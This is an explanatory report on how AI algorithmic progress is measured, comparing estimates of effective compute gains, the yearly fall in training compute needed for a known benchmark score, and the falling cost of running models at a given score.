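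Other gains lower the cost of reaching existing scores without raising the highest score. For example, Forethought mentions a paper which found that filtering training data helps at small scale, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

When curves have different slopes, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers. A figure for effective compute therefore means little unless the reference is given.

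Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. With *T* = 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further has no effect until the developer gets more compute.

They also give a reason to doubt that algorithms inherently work best at large scale. Researchers may have found methods that do because growing compute made those methods worth finding. If compute stopped growing, they might look for better ways to use small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Past slopes would then be a poor guide to what a developer with fixed compute could achieve, which matters for forecasts of AI that improves itself.

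### Scores the old method never reaches

Suppose the old method scores 80 − 60/√*C* and the new one 90 − 60/√*C*, with *C* in some convenient unit. The old method's score approaches 80 as *C* grows but never reaches it.

| Score | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.8× |
| 70 | 36 | 9 | 4× |
| 79 | 3,600 | 30 | 121× |
| 80 | out of reach | 36 | infinite |

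At any amount of compute, the new method scores exactly 10 points higher. The compute saving from the same improvement can range from a modest factor to infinity, depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the gain as undefined where the old method levels off.

The effect shows up well before the ceiling. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through its training images and needed 28 more to reach its final 79.1%. Hernandez and Brown note that if its designers had stopped at 62 passes, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. Lowering the accuracy target by 0.3 points would therefore have reduced the measured gain by almost a third.

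Hernandez and Brown also trained VGG-11, another image classifier. It advanced the absolute frontier relative to AlexNet by reaching a higher final accuracy, but it needed more compute at every level of accuracy that AlexNet reached, so its gain there was below 1. These are training curves for networks of fixed size, though, and a larger AlexNet might have reached a higher accuracy.

A benchmark's own ceiling has the opposite effect. Once a system scores 100%, a gain can only count as a saving.

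### Could anyone have scaled up the old method?

Effective compute compares a real model with a hypothetical one trained by the old method with far more compute. It is doubtful that anyone could have trained an LSTM at that scale. An LSTM has to process a passage one token at a time, while a Transformer can process all of it in parallel. A count of operations does not reflect this difference, but a training run that cannot make good use of thousands of chips at once may take too long to be worth starting.

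It is also hard to tell how well an old method would have done with proper tuning. LSTM recipes from before 2018 used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep it from memorizing the data. When Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout from a small LSTM, its loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They warn that the field spent years finding the best way to scale Transformers and that nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, or even change the slope.

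Other considerations suggest that measured gains are too small. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play video games. Scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo. If the reference is brute-force search, the ratio is so large that it means very little. In such cases they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead of a single ratio.

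For the same reason, they think their own 44× figure probably underestimates progress in image classification. The measurement starts with AlexNet, so it excludes AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems. Any measurement that starts when AI first reaches a score leaves out the earlier work needed to reach it.

### Do gains from different years multiply?

Compounding an estimated yearly efficiency gain, as people often do, can quickly lead to strange results. Epoch AI's overview gives the example of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. A tenfold gain per year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs don't look that different.

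One objection to compounding is that each year's gain may apply to something different. Suppose method A needs 100 units of compute to score 50, and a year later method B needs only 10. The year after that, method C scores 80 with 100 units, while B needs 1,000 to reach that score. Each year brought a tenfold gain, but the total gain need not be 100×. If C needs 8 units to score 50, the total gain at that score is 12.5×. At a score of 80, the total might be much more than 100×, because A might need far more than 10,000 units or never reach that score.

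Gains multiply if they are all measured at the same score. For three models A, B and C, A's compute at that score divided by B's, times B's divided by C's, equals A's divided by C's, whatever the shape of the curves relating score to compute. Hernandez and Brown measured a chain of this kind at AlexNet's accuracy, where the gain over AlexNet was 4.3× with GoogLeNet, 11× with MobileNet, 25× with the best version of ShuffleNet and 44× with EfficientNet.

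They also checked a higher score, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, and found that efficiency doubled every 17 months, compared with every 16 months at AlexNet's level. So the objection is weak for image classification between 2012 and 2019. It is stronger where curves have different slopes, as with LSTMs and Transformers. No chain of measurements at old scores can establish the gain at a score that nobody has reached.

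The gains from separate innovations do not always multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured the contribution of each of the four refinements in their modern Transformer by undoing them one at a time. The product of the individual gains was 3.43×, but the gain they measured by undoing all four at once was 1.33×. For the full change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the revised paper reports a product of 21.7× and a measured gain of 7.9×.

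They attribute this to the parts of a modern model suiting one another, so that putting back one old part hurts performance more than that part did in the old design. The exact shortfall is uncertain, because a direct comparison of training curves gives 2.7× for the four refinements instead of 1.33×. But multiplying the gains from many separate papers is likely to overestimate *E*. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a technique usually report larger gains than later tests do.

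### Copies, speed or quality

Effective compute covers training and leaves out the cost of running the model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute. But that move also shifted part of the expense from the developer's training run to the customer, so two models with equal effective compute can cost very different amounts to use.

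A developer can also use a gain to make its model cheaper or faster to run. Ryan Greenblatt proposed one way to divide the gain in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. For AI systems that already match the best human researchers, he suggests that a developer could use each tenfold increase in effective compute to run 3 times as many copies, make each copy 1.25 times as fast, and improve each copy's rank among human professionals by a factor of 20.

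Moving from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best is a tenfold improvement in rank. To extend this measure to a system that is already the best, Greenblatt imagines picking the top person from several Earths. He thinks the measure probably understates progress beyond the human range. He prefers to replace the factor of 20 with about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher on exams that people also take.

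Greenblatt calls the post "more speculative and confusing" than his usual ones. He chose the split to give some intuition, not because he thinks it is the best one. He also says that the figure of 1.2 standard deviations is less precise than it sounds and has "huge error bars".

Greenblatt's split also assumes larger gains than the relationship between training and running costs implies. Running cost per token grows only with the square root of training compute, so a developer that used a whole tenfold gain to train a smaller model of the same quality would cut its running cost by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The split includes almost that large an increase in the number of copies, plus more speed and higher quality. This is possible only if better algorithms also make models cheaper to run beyond what the training saving provides, for example by using fewer parameters for each token.

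## How fast the training compute for a known score falls

Once a model reaches a score, other developers usually reach the same score with less training compute within a year. The catch-up rate is the factor by which that compute falls per year. Published estimates range from about 3× to about 60×. After three years, a developer would need 1/27 of the original compute at the low rate and about 1/200,000 at the high one. Some of the disagreement among estimates comes from thin data, and some from researchers measuring different things under the same name.

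### Catching up with a score and raising it

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, separates catch-up progress from progress at the frontier.

Catch-up progress happens when a later model reaches a score with less training compute than the first model to reach it. Anyone can measure it from public information, using only each model's release date, score and estimated compute.

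Progress at the frontier is the amount by which better algorithms and data raise the best score, for a given growth in compute. Measuring it requires Hernandez and Brown's hypothetical model, which uses the old method and is scaled up until it matches the new one. Scher points out that if somebody had trained that model, the comparison would be another catch-up measurement.

Suppose the record in one year is 70 points, from a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, one company repeats that score with 10²⁴ FLOP and another reaches 80 points with 10²⁶. The catch-up rate is 10× per year. The gain at the frontier depends on what the old method would have scored with 10²⁶ FLOP, which these results don't show. If it would have scored 75, it gains 5 points per tenfold increase in compute and would need another factor of 10 to reach 80. If it would have scored 78, it would need only another factor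 of 1.8.

Catch-up is likely to be faster because the company that follows can train on the leader's outputs. It also knows that the score is attainable, which makes the attempt easier to fund, and it may have learned how the leader did it.

But progress at the frontier could be faster if extra compute adds little there. The old method would then have needed an enormous training run to raise the best score slightly, so a new method that achieves the same rise counts as a large compute multiplier. Gains that grow with scale, like the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, would also make progress at the frontier faster. Returns to compute diminish steeply when measured by loss, but Scher is unsure how strongly they diminish on practical tasks.

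### Scher's measurement

Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. The main analysis uses only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI labels "confident" or "likely". Eighty such models, released from March 2023 on, scored 5 points or more.

Scher then set a threshold at every fifth point of the index, from 5 to 65. For each threshold, Scher listed the models that scored at least that high, ordered them by release date, and kept only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The remaining models show the minimum training compute for that score over time. Scher fitted a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of their compute against their release dates, so a slope of −1 per year means that the compute falls tenfold each year.

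| Score of at least | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6× | 0 |

Only one model had reached 65, so that threshold has no line. The median of the 12 slopes is 16× a year, which means the required compute halves about every three months. The weighted mean is 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×, a halving every two months. Scher chose the weights by judgment and gave zero weight to thresholds with only two models on the line.

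Also considering earlier research, Scher estimates overall that the training compute needed for a known score falls 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Other ways of filtering the data mostly gave rates between 10× and 100×. Using only the "confident" compute estimates gave a median of 13× and a weighted mean of 47×.

The weighted mean depends heavily on the row for a score of 45. Without that row, the same weights give about 25× instead of 57×. The row for a score of 20, which starts with OpenAI's GPT-4, has the most models on its line, and its rate is only 9×. The median is therefore the better summary of the table.

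### Wasteful leaders and efficient ones

The line for a score of 45 starts with Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with roughly a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Anthropic was already more efficient than xAI, so the fitted line shows a difference between the two companies as a rate of change over time.

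Ho and colleagues give a more extreme case in their *Rosetta Stone* paper. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extending that monthly rate to a year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, among them Grok 4, the line for a score of 50 fell by a factor of more than 10¹⁶ per year.

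A commenter on Scher's study objected that two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, drove the results. People in the field widely believe that both developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell to 44×. The commenter withdrew the claim that the two models were the main drivers, but still thought the mean had fallen a lot for the loss of what was in effect one data point, since Grok 3 probably accounted for the whole drop.

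The rate at the threshold of 45 is still unreliable without Grok 3, because it stays above 3,000×. All six models on the original line came out within seven months, so one bad compute estimate can change the slope a lot.

The commenter also suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. This would be more informative than a single average, which describes neither case well. But the companies with the most efficient leading models seldom publish how much compute they use. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have needed less compute, but Scher had no good estimate of o1's compute and left it out. With o1 in the data, Grok 3 might never have been on the line, and the slope would have been flatter.

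The lower thresholds have a similar problem. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because the weaker models before it lack either a score or a compute estimate. OpenAI used far more compute than a score of 5 or 10 required, so those lines start too high and fall too fast. This is partly why Scher gave less weight to the thresholds of 5, 10 and 15.

Choosing the model with the least compute also favors models whose compute was underestimated. Suppose ten models used the same compute and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two. The lowest estimate will be about three times too low. As more models come out, the apparent minimum keeps falling even if there is no progress. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a fall of about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had two wrong estimates for small models. Scher corrected the obvious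 errors, but ordinary noise remains.

In an older study of image classifiers, Epoch AI also found that the choice of threshold matters: switching between an easy and a hard one could change the estimated rate by about a factor of ten.

### Practice for the test, and compute that goes uncounted

Developers train models for the kinds of tasks in current benchmarks. The index Scher used included agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, and hardly anybody trained models for these in early 2023. A small model from 2025 can therefore outscore GPT-4 on the index partly because it was trained on similar tasks. Its training text may also have included some of the test questions.

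Scher wants to know how little compute it takes to train a model that is good at the tasks people now care about, and the newer tests are appropriate for that. But they overstate how quickly the compute needed to match what GPT-4 could do in 2023 has fallen.

Ho and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such training by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report in their announcements with benchmarks they do not. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the reported ones, on a scale where the best models gain 0.55 points a year, and the difference was not statistically significant. If an advantage of that size had built up over two years, it would reduce the paper's main estimate of the yearly compute saving from 6× to about 4×. But the test cannot detect practice that helps on both kinds of benchmark.

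Scher counts mostly pre-training, the initial training on text, and assumes that post-training added less than 10% for nearly all the models, with Grok 4 a known exception. For reasoning models, Scher uses the score at the highest effort setting, so part of the apparent drop in training compute comes from using more compute each time the model runs.

Scher considers this minor, because running costs are small compared with the budgets of people who might misuse AI. One study found that a successful software exploit took about $24 of AI use. The commenter disagreed, arguing that running costs are substantial on the hardest tasks people currently use AI for, and that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the cost of a result.

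### Estimates that rely on a model of the data

The standard figure before Scher's study came from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. They collected the size, training data and loss of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation in which methods improve at a constant rate. In their fit, the pre-training compute needed to reach a given loss fell by about 3× a year, halving roughly every eight months. Their data predate reasoning models and cover only pre-training, so the result does not contradict a faster rate since then.

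Its equation also treats all laboratories in the same year as equally good. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result. A simplified version of the equation is

ln *L* = constant − *β* ln *D* − *γt* − *βε*

Here *L* is the loss, *D* the amount of training data, *t* the time in years and *ε* how much better a laboratory's methods are than that year's average. The rate of progress is *γ*/*β*, which measures how much extra data would match one year's improvement in methods. The 2024 paper does not include *ε*.

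If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data, which makes *β* too large and the estimated progress too slow. This is plausible because good data engineering and good algorithms often go together. The estimate is too fast if those laboratories use less data, which is also plausible because a company that can already win with a modest training run has less reason to pay for a larger one.

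In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% when data and quality had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

Experiments with fixed methods put *β* at about 0.37, while the 2024 paper estimated about 0.04. If the lower estimate is nine times too small, dividing by it makes the rate of compounding nine times too large. Correcting for this would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years and reduce a rate of 3× a year to about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass calculation because the two values could differ for other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

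A rate as low as 12% is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. In a February 2026 overview of software progress for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released five years later. Both models used the same amount of training compute, but the newer one scored far higher on a test of general knowledge. He derives a gain of 2× to 5× a year from this, although he accepts that Whitfill's objection is potentially devastating for the 2024 estimate.

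Laboratories differ in how much compute they need to reach the same score. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment on AI progress, notes that DeepMind's Gopher matched Cerebras-GPT and Pythia on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. Gopher was the oldest of the three, and its paper describes no algorithm that obviously explains the gap.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues avoids part of Whitfill's problem because it takes its slope from Llama models that share the same methods. Its central estimate is 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. Scher's main criticism of the method is that the slope depends on just 12 models.

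They also tried three alternatives. Estimating the slope from all models with known compute gave 2.7×, which is probably too low because larger models also tend to have better methods, and the estimate attributes some of the resulting gains to compute. A regression of score on compute and release date gave 20×, with an interval from 7× to 40×. This may be too high, because compute and methods improved together and the regression cannot reliably separate their effects. A direct comparison much like Scher's gave a median of 10×, but estimates for individual score ranges varied from 2× to 400×.

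Ho and colleagues put the direct comparison in an appendix because they trusted it least. But it is the most relevant of the four for catch-up progress, since it needs no assumption about how old methods would have scaled. Their median of 10× is close to Scher's 16×, given how few models each line contains.

| Estimate | Per year | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Loss, pre-training only, 2012 to 2023 |
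| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× | 1× to 50× | Slope from Llama families |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | 20× | 7× to 40× | Score on compute and date |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | 10× | 2× to 400× | Least compute in each score range |
| Scher, median | 16× | 2× to 30,000× | Least compute above each threshold |
| Scher, overall view | 20× | 2× to 200× | Judgment |
| Epoch AI's overview | 10× | 2× to 50× | Judgment, including post-training |

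The ranges are not comparable because some are confidence intervals, others show the spread between rows of data, and those for the two judgments are 80% intervals. The range for the 2024 paper comes from a later calculation with updated data and is wider than the original.

### Estimates from 2026

Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a known score falls 10× a year, with a range from 2× to 50×. This is the most careful recent estimate, and it covers all training compute, including post-training. Ho stresses that his number could change from one day to the next, but he trusts the general conclusion that the compute falls several times a year, because different methods are all consistent with it. The newer entries in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, give no other estimate of the rate.

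He also thinks better data explains much of the progress. Companies have replaced raw web text with heavily filtered and artificially generated text aimed at the tasks they want models to do. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Experiments on model design don't measure the effect of better data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their comparison of LSTMs and Transformers to 10²³ FLOP and got a gain of 2.23× a year by Ho's account, but they took the contribution of data from other papers and left out post-training.

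Estimates can agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that three well-known figures, which imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, describe different things. One of them, from *The Price of Progress*, is based on the price of running models.

Policy documents still cite a wide range of rates for how fast the training compute for a known score falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of 2× to 6× a year, and gives a growth rate of about 5× a year for the compute used in the largest training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose control of advanced AI, cites 3× to 60×. The lower figures mostly come from pre-training before 2024 and the higher ones from catch-up since 2023. Multiplying 60× by the growth in compute could therefore overstate progress at the frontier.

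Forecasts of AI that improves itself depend on how efficiently models run, rather than how efficiently they train. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI researchers could keep accelerating AI progress without more computers or people. This requires the amount of research AI can do per unit of compute to grow faster than the research effort needed to achieve that growth. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running models improves about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×, based mainly on *The Price of Progress* combined with three training-based estimates.

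Research staff at leading companies grew by about 2.4× a year, so the condition is barely met. This condition and a second one, on how many research tasks AI can do, both held in 49% of simulations. That share ranged from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest, and Tadepalli does not treat it as a probability. Using Scher's 16× in the model would make the efficiency condition look easy to meet, but that figure is for training a model, not running one.

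### The forecasts for September 2026

DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index on September 29, 2025, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted in the study that a year later, the least compute used to train any model with a score of 65 would be around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of 20×, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The commenter who had criticized the method predicted 3 × 10²³, a fall of about 13×, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

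Nobody can settle these forecasts as written, because the index changed. The forecasts used version 3.0, which Artificial Analysis replaced in January 2026, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. By the end of September it had removed or replaced seven of the ten original tests, and the remaining three followed in October. VentureBeat reported that the best models' scores dropped from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 came in. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 as the top model with 63, so no model scored 65 on that month's index.

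If all scores shrank in the same proportion as the top score, the old 65 would be about 45 on version 4.0. DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 50 in the summer of 2026, and Willison noted a score of 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Later changes to the index make the comparison less certain, but both models probably score above the equivalent of the old 65.

The training compute of V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B is harder to estimate. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. By this rule, Scher's central forecast of 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train V4 Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, on only 2.4 trillion tokens. For Qwen 3.8 27B it would be enough for 1.2 trillion, if all 27 billion parameters are active. Developers often use far more text, and Alibaba trained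 an earlier generation of Qwen on 18 trillion tokens.

Training on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 8 × 10²³ FLOP for V4 Flash and about 1.6 × 10²⁴ for the Qwen model. Both figures fall inside Scher's interval, but only the V4 Flash figure falls inside the commenter's. They would mean that compute fell by a factor of 2 to 5 in that year, much less than either central forecast. But the token count is an assumption, and a model with fewer active parameters may have reached the same score with less compute.

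## The falling price of a given score and the rising price of the record

A developer pays to train a model once, but running it costs money every time it answers. According to most of the recent estimates, the cost of running a model that reaches a given score falls by 5× to 13× a year. Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model has risen by 3× to 18× a year on the three benchmarks where researchers have measured it.

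### Three ways to price a score

Price per token is the easiest cost measure to look up, but it leaves out how many tokens a model needs. The cost of running a whole benchmark includes the number of tokens, but not the user's cost of dealing with wrong answers.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) proposed a third measure in *Cost-of-Pass*. For one problem and one model,

cost-of-pass = *c* / *R*,

where *c* is the expected cost of an attempt and *R* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance, a user needs 1/*R* attempts on average, so the formula gives the expected cost of one correct answer. The three measures can rank the same two models differently:

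| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $1 | $4 |
| Tokens per question | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 80% | 30% |
| Cost of 1,000 questions | $20 | $8 |
| Cost-of-pass | 2.5 cents | 2.7 cents |

Model A has the lower token price, model B is cheaper to run on the benchmark, and model A is slightly cheaper per correct answer.

The formula assumes that a retry after a failure is as likely to succeed as the first attempt and that checking an answer costs nothing. If model B always solves the same 30% of questions and always fails on the others, retrying wastes money, and the average of 2.7 cents is misleading because model B cannot solve most questions at any price. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost of each problem separately. They also include a human expert as an option, so a problem that no model can solve costs what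 the expert charges. Checking an answer is free for a sum with a known answer but can be expensive for a legal memo.

### Epoch AI's range of 9× to 900×

Epoch AI's 2025 price study uses the price per token. Whenever a model set a record on one of six benchmarks, its score became a threshold. The researchers then went through later models in order of release and kept each one that scored at least as high and cost less than every model before it. This gives the lowest price of a score in dollars per million tokens, with three input tokens for every output token. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of these prices gives the yearly rate of price change.

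In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 53% for $0.12. The price of GPT-4's score had fallen by a factor of about 310 in 21 months. The fitted line shows the price falling by a factor of 40 a year, although the first and last prices alone give only about 27.

Across all the thresholds, prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×. Judging by the fitted prices, the fastest decline was for GPT-4o's score on GPQA-Diamond. That fit uses only four prices, the fewest the method accepts, over seven months. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, a factor of about 60, and the fit extrapolates this to a full year. The slowest decline was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, where the price fell from $3.25 to $0.12 in 18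 months.

Both lines end with Phi 4 at the same price in the same month. The rates differ by a factor of 100 because one line starts later and at a higher price. The first model to reach a score tends to be expensive, which makes the first few months of decline look steep. Epoch AI warned that the fastest rates might not last.

### The Price of Progress

Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs instead. They took the lowest token prices that any provider had offered at each date, recovered from archived web pages, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used. Then they fitted the equation

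ln(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × *t* + error,

in which *t* is time in years and *β*₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of price when the score stays the same. A *β*₂ of −1.67, for example, means that the price falls by a factor of 5.3 each year.

The main sample contains only models that no earlier model dominated, since a customer who cares only about the benchmark would not buy the others. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025.

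| Benchmark | Yearly fall, undominated models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.8× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 1.6× |

By one summary, the price of a given score falls 5× to 10× a year. The SWE-bench Verified estimate rests on 13 models, and its uncertainty interval includes no fall in price. Prices fell more slowly across all models than among those on the cost-capability frontier, perhaps because many developers care more about speed or about abilities the benchmark does not test.

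When they sorted the GPQA-Diamond results by score, the price fell 31× a year in the highest range and 1.7× in the lowest. They suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the stronger models more. But sorting by score range probably exaggerates the contrast, because it understates the fall at the bottom. At the top, the first models to reach a new score are usually expensive, as in Epoch AI's data.

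### What is left for algorithms

A price can fall because a model needs less computation, because chips get cheaper or because sellers accept lower profits. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes using models with open weights. Any company can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If the prices of closed models fall faster than those of open-weight models, they attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins. For hardware, they use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, a factor of 1.43.

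| | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall, all undominated models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Yearly fall, undominated open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Share due to competition | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Share due to hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Remainder for algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The first row is the product of the last three. The remainder is close to 3× on both benchmarks, even though the total fall is twice as large on one as on the other. "Algorithms" here covers everything except hardware and margins, including better training data and distillation.

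The 3× figure depends heavily on the choice of sample. When dominated models are included, the price of open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond fell only 1.2× a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. The estimate therefore describes the best open-weight models and is a poor guide to typical ones. The share attributed to competition is also uncertain, because a closed company may have cut its costs with techniques it never published, and the calculation would count that saving as a lower margin.

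The estimated fall in price depends as much on the method as on the sample. In an earlier forum post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues applied two methods to open-weight models on a test of general knowledge. Prices fell about 12× a year when they followed the cheapest model in each score range, but 3× to 4× a year when they used a regression like the one above. They also found that input tokens were getting cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens. Reasoning models use mostly output tokens, so a price index that gives input three times the weight of output overstates how much cheaper these models have become.

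### Why the two studies disagree

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons their rates are so much lower than Epoch AI's: they count tokens, study a later period, and have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Counting tokens explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI tested this for six of its trends. In the one with the largest difference, the price per token fell 400× a year and the cost of the whole evaluation fell 200×. That test could not show the effect of reasoning models, because Epoch AI had left them out of its main analysis, considering their token prices misleading.

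Prices seem to have fallen unusually fast in 2024, rather than in the early days as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. When Epoch AI removed all data from before January 2024, its median rate of price decline rose from 50× to 200×. Epoch AI's data end soon after 2024, while Gundlach and colleagues' data miss the early days but continue through most of 2025.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) looked for a break in the trend of listed prices and found the strongest one in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, against GPT-4's $30, and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. Du also estimates that the best available quality for the money improved about fourfold during 2024 and hardly at all in 2025. This estimate is weak because it ranks models purely by quality per dollar. Only two of 318 models count as efficient by this standard, both priced at one cent per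 million tokens, so it can't measure progress among strong models.

The studies also start their lines in different places. Each of Epoch AI's lines begins with the model that set the record, which is often the most expensive model that will ever reach that score. That starting price has much less influence on a regression over dozens of models.

### Results from 2026

The cost of reaching a given score can fall even when the price per token rises, because newer models may need fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort solved about 27% of them using 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort matched that score with 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold,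 or roughly fivefold at an annual rate. A price-per-token index would have recorded this as a price increase.

The same article puts the general trend at very roughly 5× to 10× a year. It acknowledges that Epoch AI's 2025 study is not ideal evidence because it left out reasoning models and probably gave too much credit to models trained with the benchmarks in mind.

Epoch AI repeated the measurement in September 2026. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given score had fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year, since 2023. The study tracks the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the cost of a given score has fallen four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and six times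 as fast as the cost of computing.

Their example is a score of 75% on GPQA-Diamond, which cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model released on January 31, 2025. They call the model o3, but that is the release date of the smaller o3-mini. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. At the average rate of 13× a year, the price would have fallen by a factor of less than 50, so the example is a poor basis for a forecast.

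By contrast, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a much slower fall. Statistical agencies usually measure software prices with a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same product over time. AI companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, so a matched-model index misses the improvement. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logarithms, or about 7%, while a quality-adjusted index fell by 0.51, or about 40%. All of the decline in the quality-adjusted index came from rising capability.

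A fall of 40% a year is only a factor of 1.7, far below Roodman's 13×. But Roodman tracks the cheapest model at each score, while the index covers token prices across the whole market, including models that nobody would choose for price alone. The size of the index's decline also depends on how far apart the capability scale places the models, so two scales that rank models identically can still give different rates.

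| Estimate | Fall per year | What it prices |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 9× to 900×, median 50× | Tokens, cheapest non-reasoning model at each score |
| Erol and colleagues, 2025 | 24.5× and 3.2× | Correct answers on two mathematics tests |
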